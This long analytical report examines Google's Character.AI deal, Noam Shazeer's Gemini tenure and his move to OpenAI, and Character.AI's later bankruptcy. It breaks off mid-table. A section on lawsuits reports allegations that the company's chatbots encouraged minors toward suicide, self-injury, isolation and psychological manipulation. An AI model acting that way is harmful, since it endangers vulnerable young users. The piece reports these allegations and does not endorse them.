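The term "soft landing" fits Character.AI, which no longer had to pay to train large models, better than its investors, who made a good profit. Whether competition suffered depends on what would have happened without the deal. If Character.AI was about to stop building models anyway, as its new leadership implied, Google removed a competitor that was already leaving. If it would have found new funding or joined xAI or Meta, the loss was greater. A merger review could have checked the companies' internal documents for the answer before the deal closed. The legal case for the deal's form is the stronger one, but the critics are right that a company with Google's market power completed a $2.7 billion transaction without that review.

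### What Google gave up

Avoiding a takeover also had disadvantages for Google. It got no shares, so it would not have profited if the app had become a great success. The licence did not keep the technology from competitors either, and demanding fully exclusive rights would have brought the deal back under the filing rules.

A licence with hires may also limit what a startup can do for its staff. In an ordinary takeover, employees often receive some of their unvested shares early. Siegler, in *An OpenAI Acquisition Turns Into a Google 'Hackqusition'*, suggests that Windsurf may have avoided this because early vesting could have made the deal look like a takeover to regulators. Character.AI's two-year payout guarantee did not speed up vesting either.

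Finally, the buyer has no control over the company left behind. Within days of Google's deal with Windsurf, another AI coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the startup. Google likewise had no stake that let it direct Character.AI's products or finances. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their teenage children, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

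## What did Google get from Shazeer's 22 months back?

Google got almost two years of Shazeer's work as a technical co-lead of Gemini. The company was behind OpenAI when he returned in August 2024. In late 2025 it briefly had what many observers considered the best AI model in the world. By the time he left in June 2026, it was falling behind again, especially in coding. So little of his work is public that nobody outside Google can measure how much he contributed to these changes. But the $2.7 billion fee was tiny compared with the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so even a modest contribution might have repaid it.

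### His job

About three weeks after the deal, Google told its staff that Shazeer would be a technical lead of Gemini, according to Cai's *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (2024). He joined Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, a senior DeepMind researcher, in that role. He had known Dean since 2000, when Dean was his mentor and office mate. This was his second return to Google. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he seemed to join the company every 12 years. He had left for a few years before 2012, then came back after he visited his wife there for lunch and happened to sit next to Dean's research group.

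By May 2026 Gemini had a fourth co-lead, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. Google recorded a conversation among the four that month, and The Transcript Desk published an edited version as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Kavukcuoglu said that Dean focused on hardware and Shazeer on models, that Vinyals was moving from models to agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), and that he himself looked after the overall direction and the links with Google's products. When the host asked about projects outside work, Shazeer said he was "just trying to make the model smarter". He announced his move to OpenAI about a month later.

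The two interviews give some idea of what interested him. He told Patel that arithmetic on modern chips takes very few resources, while moving data around takes comparatively many. He had tackled the same problem in 2019 with multi-query attention. He also wanted chip designers and algorithm designers to work together. His example was storing numbers with fewer digits, which could greatly increase the work a chip does for its cost. Algorithm designers normally refuse because it adds risk and is irritating to work with, so chip designers never build for it. In 2026 he talked about learning from less data. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, he said, whereas a model trains on trillions to reach roughly similar abilities.

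These are research interests, though, and neither interview identifies a part of Gemini that he designed. The main technical paper from his time at Google, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), doesn't settle the matter either. It lists Shazeer among 3,295 authors, and their order is a poor guide to who did what. The initials of the first 43 names contain a hidden message, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*.

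The paper does show how much Google relied on Shazeer's earlier ideas. Gemini 2.5 is a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, and the paper cites his 2017 work on both. But he published that work seven years before the deal, so Google could have used it without rehiring him.

### From behind to the front, and back again

In mid-2024, companies were racing to turn language models into products, and Google "wasn't winning", Fast Company wrote that December. Google's AI search answers had recently included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

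Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model released in December 2024, was the first release after Shazeer's return to suggest a recovery. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, so it can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Google trained this ability with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reasoning built in, followed in March 2025. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported that the model outperformed the leading models at the time on various tests.

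Google's own figures show how far it had come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, its leading model of 2024.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 30.5% | 74.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (writing and editing code in several languages) | 16.9% | 82.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 34.2% | 67.2% |

The newer model also scored 122 points higher on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A lead of that size means winning about two comparisons in three. In May 2025 Google announced Deep Think, a mode for Gemini 2.5 that considers several hypotheses before answering. It led LiveCodeBench at the time.

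These results mostly compare Google with its own past, and rivals were improving too. Google's strongest position against them came with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model won immediate praise for reasoning and coding, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025). In early December Goldman (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" over the competition, as Google had done three years earlier over ChatGPT. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model first "for a brief moment", its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith later told Nolan (2026) for a Fortune report on DeepMind's troubles.

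The lead did not last. In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model, and promised the more powerful 3.5 Pro for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given coding enough priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. If that is right, the problem began about a year before Shazeer left, and before Gemini 3 came out.

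Outsiders took longer to notice that Google's models had fallen behind. As late as 22 May 2026, the New York Times article described a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google had recovered and caught up. Google said that the number of regular Gemini users had more than doubled in a year, to 900 million. That number kept rising after the models had fallen behind. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that it had reached more than 950 million a month by August. Google can offer Gemini to the users of its other products, so the number of Gemini users is a weak measure of how good the model is.

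By August, Hill-Smith placed Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Google had quietly cancelled 3.5 Pro and had no chance of returning to the front. That forecast was much too gloomy, as Google's next model, Gemini 4, was among the strongest publicly available by December 2026.

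### How much of this was his doing?

News reports on Shazeer's departure gave him a good deal of credit. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, a Reuters report in The Standard, described him as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT, and The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* called him "a principal architect" of Google's models. These descriptions are vague about what he did, and the timing of the work suggests some caution in crediting him.

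Gemini began in early 2023, about a year and a half before Shazeer came back. Google then had two large AI groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, each building its own language models. Dean recalled writing a half-page memo in which he called it silly to split the company's best ideas and computing power between them. Google merged the groups, and Gemini was the result. In the 2026 conversation, Shazeer agreed that one unified team was better than five small ones, but he was running Character.AI when Google merged the groups.

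Some of the progress after his return also came from work already under way. The training data for Gemini 2.0 ended in June 2024, two months before he arrived, so Google had probably settled much of that generation's design by the time he returned. He could still have influenced its later training, and he had more opportunity to shape Gemini 2.5, whose data ran to January 2025.

The Gemini team describes many improvements behind that model. Google trained it on a newer generation of its own chips, linking several groups of 8,960 across multiple data centres. Chips failed several times an hour, but new software let the rest resume after tens of seconds instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. The team also filtered its data better, included more computer code and used more computation for reinforcement learning. Changes to the model's architecture made training more stable.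 Given his role, Shazeer may have been most involved in the architecture, but no public breakdown shows how much each change contributed.

There is still a reasonable case that he mattered a great deal. Axios wrote after he left that the most sought-after researchers contribute more than papers and code, because they know which ideas to pursue, have experience with enormous experiments and can attract other scientists. Dean's description of how Gemini's teams worked makes this plausible. Many people shared limited computing power to run small experiments, then presented their results and combined the promising ones. Someone who can tell early which idea will still work in a much larger model could save the company months, and little of that contribution would appear in a technical paper.

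Kavukcuoglu called having this group of leaders together "one of the most important factors in our success". This is weak evidence because he said it in a promotional conversation with Shazeer beside him, but he was in a good position to know.

If Shazeer deserves credit for Gemini 3, he may also bear some responsibility for the decline that followed, since he was a co-lead while Google neglected coding. Kan and colleagues absolve him and Dean. They blame Google for being slow, bureaucratic and timid, and for selling large amounts of computing power to competitors such as Anthropic. But if Google's choices about computing power explain the decline, they probably explain much of the recovery before it too. The evidence is consistent with Shazeer having helped lead a very large project, but it gives no reason to think that the recovery depended on him.

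### The licence and the other researchers

It does not appear to be public whether Google ever used the Character.AI models it licensed, or whether the people it hired from the startup brought methods from there into Gemini.

Almost as little is known about the roughly 30 researchers who came with the founders. The Decoder wrote that Google brought back Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their research team specifically to improve its reasoning models. Those models improved soon afterwards, but so did the rest of Gemini, and the group's contribution is unclear. Google made Shazeer a lead of its main AI project but does not seem to have announced a comparable post for De Freitas.

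It is not public whether De Freitas still works at Google or how many of his former colleagues remain there. Kan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning had recently left. Some of them may have come from Character.AI, but Kan and colleagues do not say so. Anyone from the group who stayed is still doing work that the fee helped to pay for, so the number who remain matters for judging the deal.

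Google also lost Dean and Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Shazeer from the start. On 5 August 2026, seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, the company confirmed that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He was starting a company called Discovery Loop and Vinyals was joining him, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google will invest in the new company and supply it with computing, so it keeps some connection with both men. Kavukcuoglu, the only remaining co-lead, took over running DeepMind from Hassabis. Google had kept the full group of co-leads together for less than two years.

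### What the fee comes to per month

About 22.5 months passed between 2 August 2024 and 17 June 2026. If the whole $2.7 billion was for Shazeer's work in that time, Google paid about $120 million a month, or almost $4 million a day, not counting his salary and any Google shares he received.

That way of counting treats the licence and the other researchers as worthless. The table shows how the figure changes under other assumptions.

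| What counts as the price of Shazeer's work | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fee | $2.7 billion | $120 million |
| The fee minus $193 million for the licence | $2.51 billion | $111 million |
| Half of that $2.51 billion, with the other half for his colleagues | $1.25 billion | $56 million |
| Only what Shazeer himself probably received | $750 million to $1 billion | $33 million to $44 million |
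| An equal share for each of the 32 people hired | $84 million | $3.8 million |

The $193 million is all the money Character.AI had raised from investors, so it roughly approximates what its technology cost to build. Even at that price, the licence hardly changes the result. Splitting the remainder in half is arbitrary. It would be reasonable if Google valued the other 31 people together as highly as Shazeer, but reports about why Google made the deal suggest it valued him more.

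The money Shazeer received doesn't measure what Google had to pay to get him. Splitting the price equally among the 32 researchers gives $84 million each, which is clearly too low for Shazeer, since Google would hardly have paid that much per researcher if he had not been one of them. Google probably paid between $56 million and $111 million a month for his work.

The longer the group's members stay, the less Google will have paid per person per month. If the other 31 all stayed for four years, the fee would come to about $1.8 million per person per month. If most of them have already left, the figure is much higher.

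### What would repay it?

The $2.7 billion fee was 0.07% of Alphabet's value in late November 2025, soon after Gemini 3 came out. Alphabet was then worth $3.8 trillion, and its share price had risen 68% since the start of the year, according to CMSWire. That implies it had been worth about $2.26 trillion in January and gained roughly $1.5 trillion in 11 months. The deal would have paid for itself if it had been responsible for 0.18% of that gain.

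Gemini produced only part of the gain. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told CMSWire that people began buying the stock again when they realised Google could make a product as good as ChatGPT. But Google's cloud business was also booming, search was strong, and a chip deal with Anthropic had reassured investors. If Gemini accounted for half of the gain, the people and technology from Character.AI would have had to produce still only about 0.35% of Gemini's effect.

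Google cannot spend a rise in its share price, however, and the rise can disappear. Gemini's earnings are a stricter test. Kan and colleagues estimated that in the second quarter of 2026 Gemini was bringing in revenue at a rate of $12 billion a year. If, purely for illustration, 30% of that were profit and the deal had produced a tenth of the profit, Google would gain $360 million a year and need seven and a half years to recover the fee. This test is too strict, because it leaves out income from Google's search engine and other products, which Gemini also improves. The deal therefore looks rather expensive judged only by what customers pay for Gemini, though very cheap next to the gain in Alphabet's market value.

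### A waste or a bargain?

IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* ranked the deal among the most expensive bets on talent ever to disappoint a technology company. That judgment depends on two assumptions, that Google was paying for Shazeer to stay a long time and that his early departure cancelled most of the benefit. The first is probably right, since a company is unlikely to spend $2.7 billion on a researcher it expects to leave within two years.

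The second is harder to defend. Google keeps the models and code he worked on, though a model from 2025 is soon out of date, and his colleagues keep what they learned from him. According to the article itself, many people credited him with helping Gemini catch up, which is a large part of what Google wanted.

The opposite view, that $2.7 billion was a cheap price for Gemini's recovery, assumes that Gemini would have recovered noticeably later, or not at all, without Shazeer. No public evidence establishes this, and much of the work had begun before he arrived. It also assumes that Google could not have found similar help for less. Google had thousands of people working on Gemini and could have spent the money on more computing power or hiring dozens of other researchers.

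The bargain view is still the more convincing of the two, because it can be right even if Shazeer didn't save Gemini. If he sped up Gemini's recovery by even a few weeks, the fee was probably worth paying. The argument would fail only if he contributed almost nothing, which is unlikely for one of the three or four people directing the project. But Google did not get a lasting lead or a lasting team of leaders, and if it meant to buy those, it paid too much.

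Neither verdict takes proper account of his value to competitors. For 22 months Shazeer worked for Google rather than OpenAI. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reported Altman's June 2026 statement that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days, so keeping him away from OpenAI may have benefited Google considerably. That benefit ended when he left, and OpenAI now gains from his experience leading Gemini. A contract can forbid him to share Google's code and trade secrets, but he can still use his judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

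## Why did Shazeer leave for OpenAI in June 2026?

Shazeer gave no reason when he announced his move and does not seem to have given one since. The job he took suggests that he wanted to work on new designs for AI models. Bloomberg reported that Google had moved computing power away from one of his projects shortly before the announcement, but no public evidence shows that he left because of it. OpenAI's planned share listing may have helped attract him, though he was already very rich. Commentators have also suggested that Google's slow approvals or a dispute over his posts on internal forums drove him away, but they inferred this largely from his past.

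### The announcement

OpenAI told its employees on Wednesday 17 June that Shazeer was joining, according to Long Yue's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn based on reporting by The Information. Shazeer then confirmed the news on X. Some reports date his post to 18 June because it was already Thursday in Universal Time. He wrote that he was excited to join OpenAI, that the decision had been difficult and that he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google. He mentioned no complaint, and it was not immediately clear when he would leave, according to the Reuters report in The Standard.

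Altman replied that hiring Shazeer "only took 10 years", about as long as OpenAI had existed, and that he expected it to be worth the wait (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was grateful for his "meaningful contributions", according to IBTimes UK. These friendly replies don't suggest a quarrel, but public statements about a departure rarely reveal one.

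Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, welcomed Shazeer as head of architecture research in a post reproduced by Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Chen praised his work on the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and fast decoding. Chang (2026) also reported in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that Shazeer would research methods of building models. OpenAI had therefore settled his role by the time the news came out, so the two sides had probably been talking for a while.

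There appears to be no public information on whether other companies tried to hire him at the same time or whether Google made a counter-offer. Several large companies had shown interest in Character.AI in 2024, so OpenAI was probably not the only one to approach him two years later, but this is a guess.

### The project that lost its computing power

The most specific explanation is that, shortly before Shazeer left, Google shifted the computing power for one of his projects to a larger pre-training team in London. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, before developers refine its behaviour. Bloomberg reported the shift in an article about two other researchers who were leaving, which The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) dates to 24 June, a week after Shazeer's announcement. Julia Love, the reporter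 who broke the story, described the shift in an interview on Bloomberg's television channel. She said its purpose seemed to be better collaboration, but added that "we're still piecing it together".

Losing computing power matters to a researcher because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a large experiment can show whether it does. Computing power was also scarce at Google, and if Shazeer was unhappy about losing it, other researchers there had similar complaints. A month before his announcement, Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had to wait in line for its machines. In August, Tech Brew relayed a CNBC report that Google's researchers were frustrated because its sales of computing power to rivals such as Anthropic limited their own projects.

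Love did not say that the transfer made him leave, but others did. Huxiu's *谷歌病了* ("Google is ill", 2026) retold Bloomberg's report and concluded that Shazeer had left both times because the organisation would not let him get things done. In 2021 Google had refused to release his chatbot, and in 2026 it took away his computing power. However, the article includes no statement from Shazeer or from anyone who discussed the decision with him.

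"Shortly before" could mean a few days or several weeks. If it was days, Shazeer had probably already been negotiating with OpenAI, and the transfer could at most have confirmed his decision. Google might also have moved the resources because his managers suspected he was leaving, although no report says so. It is also unclear what the project was, how much computing it lost and whether he objected.

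He had spoken in favour of a single unified team only a month earlier, so he had at least accepted the general idea behind the transfer. He could still have resented losing his own resources.

### The dispute over his internal posts

In 2025 The Information reported that Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal discussion forums about transgender identity, Gaza and other topics. That spring he replied to a post about supporting transgender and nonbinary colleagues that he did not believe humans have "an attribute called gender". He added that others had a right to their beliefs but he did not share them. Google deleted his posts, according to the report, though TipRanks, summarizing it, wrote that moderators had removed some of his comments.

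Huxiu's commentary of 18 June treats this as one of his reasons for leaving, arguing that Google's limits on what employees may say did not suit his personality and claiming that OpenAI has a more open atmosphere. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Shazeer stayed at Google for about a year after the post about gender and was still a co-lead of Gemini when he left. The dispute may have made working there less pleasant for him, his colleagues or both, but nothing public links it to his decision.

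### Pay and the planned share listing

OpenAI was preparing to go public when it hired Shazeer. According to IBTimes UK, it had filed a confidential draft of its listing documents with the US securities regulator in June and was aiming to list as early as September. Employees who receive shares before a listing can gain a great deal if public investors value the company more highly, and they can usually sell their shares more easily afterwards.

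The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* gives valuable shares as a likely reason for that month's departures from Google, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both approaching a stock market listing. But the article was explaining the moves of four researchers together, three of whom went to Anthropic, and gives no details of Shazeer's terms. It also cites a finding by the venture-capital firm SignalFire that engineers were 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as in the other direction. That suggests a wider problem at Google, but it does little to explain a move to OpenAI.

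Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that shares in AI companies could turn early employees into billionaires. Shazeer joined OpenAI more than ten years after its founding, when its value had already risen enormously, but a large enough grant could still have been worth a lot. At a hypothetical valuation of $1 trillion, a 0.1% stake in OpenAI would be worth $1 billion, the top of the estimated range for what Shazeer received from the Character.AI deal. OpenAI's actual offer to him is not public.

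In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Fortune's AI editor Kahn (2026) thought it unlikely that Shazeer left for money, although he considered that the simplest explanation. Kahn noted that Shazeer was already extremely well paid, on top of the hundreds of millions of dollars he was thought to have made in 2024. Shazeer had probably also received a special class of Google stock options that vest faster than usual. Google had begun offering these to leading DeepMind researchers because companies such as Meta were trying to lure them away with enormous pay packages. Kahn presumed that any period Shazeer had to stay to collect his money from the 2024 deal was over, but no such terms are public.

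Kahn's argument is weaker for Shazeer than for John Jumper, the Nobel Prize-winning DeepMind researcher who left for Anthropic in the same week. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and thought Jumper was not mainly interested in money, but wrote that he did not know Shazeer. Shazeer's wealth also doesn't rule out money as a motive. But Shazeer has never publicly given pay as a reason for changing jobs, and Google could afford to match almost any offer. The planned listing probably explains the timing of his move better than his decision to move, because anyone thinking of joining OpenAI had a reason to do it before the shares began trading.

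### Impatience with Google

Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it would not release his chatbot, so it was natural to suspect the same frustration in 2026. Kahn also writes that Shazeer is the suspected author of an anonymous memo, later leaked, that criticised Google as too bureaucratic, slow and afraid of risk to beat smaller rivals in AI. Even if he did write it, the memo describes Google as it was when he left in 2021.

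Some evidence suggests that Google had not changed enough. In June 2026, current and former employees, and others who knew DeepMind well, gave Kahn the impression that the old criticisms still applied. Employees routinely called its culture bureaucratic, "sometimes bordering on sclerotic". Huxiu argued in its first commentary that even after Shazeer's return, conversational products still had to pass reviews by several departments, which could take months, whereas OpenAI releases a product quickly once the technology works. Huxiu published this on the day the news broke in China, and its argument relies heavily on what happened years earlier to Meena, the first version of the chatbot.

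By 2026, however, Google was releasing its models to the public, and Shazeer was one of the people in charge of them. If approvals frustrated him again, he at least had much more influence over what Google released.

He may have been more concerned about the pace of work on the models. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and planned to follow it with 3.5 Pro in June. Kahn noted that Anthropic had meanwhile released two significant updates to its Claude Opus model and introduced Mythos, a new class of models especially strong at programming and cybersecurity. Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards. A researcher who wanted to work on the leading models could have found OpenAI more attractive for that reason alone, although as a co-lead Shazeer shared responsibility for where Google's models stood.

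Kahn also reports the argument for Google's caution, that a company with billions of users and large profits to protect can't take the same risks as a startup that is still losing money. He suspected that some of Google's senior managers thought the company only needed to keep roughly level with its rivals, because it could put its models into products that people already used. That strategy may make sense for shareholders, but it gives an ambitious researcher less reason to stay.

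### The chance to work on new architectures

An architecture, such as the transformer, is the basic design of a neural network. It determines what kinds of calculation the network performs and how they fit together. According to Long, Shazeer's task at OpenAI is to look for new architectures while continuing to develop the transformer, a task close to the work that made him famous.

Shazeer was already working on models at Google, but he shared the leadership of a very large project, and Google had to keep releasing new versions of Gemini to compete. The OpenAI position is, at least on paper, a research post with a narrower subject. A search for a successor to the transformer could take years and find nothing. Such a project can easily lose chips to a model that a company has promised to release the following month.

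No source says this happened to Shazeer, but it could connect his new job with Bloomberg's report. If the project that lost its computing power was an attempt at a new architecture, OpenAI may have offered him a chance to continue that kind of work with more support. Otherwise, the transfer may have had little to do with his choice.

The evidence for this explanation is the job itself, which senior people at OpenAI described publicly, so it is firmer than a guess about his personality or finances. But a job description shows only what OpenAI wanted from him and what he agreed to do, which explains why he chose OpenAI better than why he wanted to leave Google. He could have been tired of Google for any of the reasons above and then taken the most interesting job on offer. Still, an interest in architectures is the only motive that fits both his new job and most of his earlier career, so it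 is the best available guess about what drew him to OpenAI.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares closed about 5% lower on Monday 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper announced he was leaving. It was their steepest one-day fall since May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

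Reports differ on how much value Alphabet lost. Parameter, a financial news site, gave a closing price of $349.56 and a loss of $225 billion, while IBTimes UK put the loss at $264 billion. If a 5% fall erased $225 billion, Alphabet had been worth about $4.5 trillion. The IBTimes UK figure would be nearly 6% of that, so it may reflect a lower price during the day. Huxiu reported in its second article that the shares were down about 7% at one point.

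Shazeer's departure does not explain the whole loss. He announced it on Wednesday evening, after the US markets had closed, and investors could trade on the news all day on Thursday. The shares held up at first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Jumper announced his departure on Friday 19 June, when the markets were closed for a public holiday. By Monday, investors had two departures to consider and could see them as the start of a trend.

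Other bad news came at the same time. Over the weekend Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had described AI as "commoditized", meaning that customers can easily switch between companies' models. Investors were also worried about Alphabet's spending on AI. A headline beside Kahn's article reported that markets had tumbled worldwide as investors adjusted their expectations of the US central bank, and that SpaceX had lost $400 billion in value. Alphabet owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, whose shares fell 10% on the Monday, according to the investment site Rallies.

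The SpaceX stake can explain only a small part of Alphabet's fall. Even if SpaceX lost the full $400 billion that day, Alphabet's stake would have lost less than $20 billion, under a tenth of the company's $225 billion loss. The general decline does not fully explain the rest, because Alphabet did worse than other large technology companies. So some of the loss was probably a reaction to the two departures, but there is no reliable way to say how much.

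The size of the fall also makes it doubtful that investors were pricing in only the loss of two people's work. Half of $225 billion is more than 40 times what Google paid in the whole Character.AI deal. Investors more likely took the departures as a sign of trouble at DeepMind, which would reduce the value of much more than two jobs. The research firm Morningstar thought the market had overreacted. Morningstar's *Alphabet* kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share, about 24% above Monday's closing price, and called the fall a buying opportunity.

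On 24 June Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler, who worked on AI coding, and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on pre-training, were leaving Google for Anthropic. Love cautioned that this was still a small number of people, but said that few researchers anywhere could make a real difference to such models. Hassabis had told an interviewer the day before that movement between laboratories was normal and that Google had the largest and broadest research team, according to Huxiu's second article. Such movement is normal, but it also matters which researchers leave.

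### Who replaced him, and what he has done since

Google does not seem to have named a direct successor to Shazeer. The other three co-leads remained until August, when Dean and Vinyals left and Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind. Google said that Dean's departure and the change in DeepMind's leadership were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu, the only remaining co-lead, then had overall responsibility for Gemini. It is less clear who took over Shazeer's day-to-day work on the models. The London pre-training team may have absorbed some of it, since it had already received the computing power from one of his projects.

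Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, wrote in a post he later deleted that Gemini's leadership had left and that more people would follow. Fortune (2026) reported that Pichai told staff Google still had the talent, computing power and distribution it needed to compete.

Less is known about his work at OpenAI. The descriptions of his job date from June and cover what the company hired him to do. There appears to be no public information on which architectures he has tried, how many people work for him or whether any OpenAI product uses his ideas. Companies settle much of a large model's design months before release, so he probably contributed little to the models OpenAI released in the second half of 2026.

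## What became of Character.AI after its founders left?

Character.AI lasted a little over two years without its founders. It replaced its own models with ones adapted from other companies, halved its spending on computing and began selling advertising, but its income never covered the cost of running its chatbots. Lawsuits over harm to minors added to its expenses, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when Disney was already hiring most of its remaining staff. The Google deal probably did not cause the failure, since the company was losing large sums before August 2024, but the deal removed the people most likely to have found it more money.

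### Running on other companies' models

After the deal, Character.AI had perhaps $200 million of the licence fee. The fee had also bought out the investors, so the staff probably owned most of the company. The new managers therefore had few outside owners to satisfy, but no venture firm had a stake to protect by investing more.

Karandeep Anand later replaced Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive. Colin Adams had replaced Anand by the time of the bankruptcy, so the company had three chief executives in 26 months.

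Character.AI stopped developing its own models after the deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It instead used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to run and adapt, and gave them post-training, which is further training that fits a finished model to a particular purpose. In his declaration to the bankruptcy court, Adams listed this change among the company's savings, along with cheaper chips and a smaller staff. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises a report on the declaration by the news site 404 Media.

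Open-weight models saved money, but any competitor could start from the same ones. Character.AI still had its app, its library of characters and its audience. That audience seems to have stopped growing. Capital Brief reported 20 million monthly users for October 2024, and PYMNTS gave the same number for February 2025. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) gave "over 20 million" for January 2026, but it may have relied on older figures.

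In mid-2025 the company was looking for a buyer or new funding. Its revenue was running at about $30 million a year, mostly from the $9.99 monthly subscription, and it hoped to reach $50 million by year-end. PYMNTS calculated that a price of $1 billion would be 33 times its revenue, a multiple roughly in line with those of other AI apps. That price would have matched the company's March 2023 valuation, but it was well under half the valuation implied by Google's payment a year earlier. No sale followed. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

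### The lawsuits over harm to minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at the age of 14, and she blamed the long, intimate chats he had had with the app's characters (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Setzer died in February 2024, about six months before the Google deal, while the founders were still running the company.

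Garcia sued Google, alleging that it had helped create the product. She argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google had then supported the startup with money, staff and technology. Google replied that it was a separate company from Character.AI and had neither designed nor managed the app.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead. Her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of the app, its language model, and for aiding the startup's alleged wrongdoing. Google could not get out of the case early by arguing that Character.AI was a separate company. The ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would be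 enough for a lawsuit.

The deal was structured in a way that should have left the startup's liabilities with the startup, but Google still had to defend itself over an app it had not bought. Garcia might have sued Google even if Shazeer had never returned, because her son died before the deal and her claims relied heavily on Google's earlier connections with the founders.

In September 2025 other parents of minors filed three more suits against the two companies, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. They blamed the chatbots for a suicide, a suicide attempt and other harm. On 7 January 2026 Law360 reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. The companies did not disclose the terms, including what the families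 received and how much of it, if any, came from Google. Because the cases ended in settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the settlements, alleging that it encouraged suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and that it exposed minors to sexual content. The complaint also named Shazeer and De Freitas, so both men still faced claims over a startup they had left 17 months earlier. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) and the state's Board of Medicine, which licenses doctors, sued in May. Regulators in other countries also opened investigations.

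### The ban on under-18 chats

Fortune (2025) reported that on 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, the average time daily users had spent on the app in 2023, and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

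The ban affected the company's core audience, since most of its users were between 13 and 25. But the effect on revenue is hard to judge. Minors may have been less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, and each hour they spent chatting cost the company money. About a year after the ban, minors held over 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts, or roughly a tenth. The true share may be higher if some of them gave a false age, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how much each person used the app.

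### What the company earned and spent

Adams's declaration is the best evidence on the company's finances. The table gives the amounts that 404 Media took from it, as Bot Mutiny reports them. The monthly averages for 2026 are the January to August totals, $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff, divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
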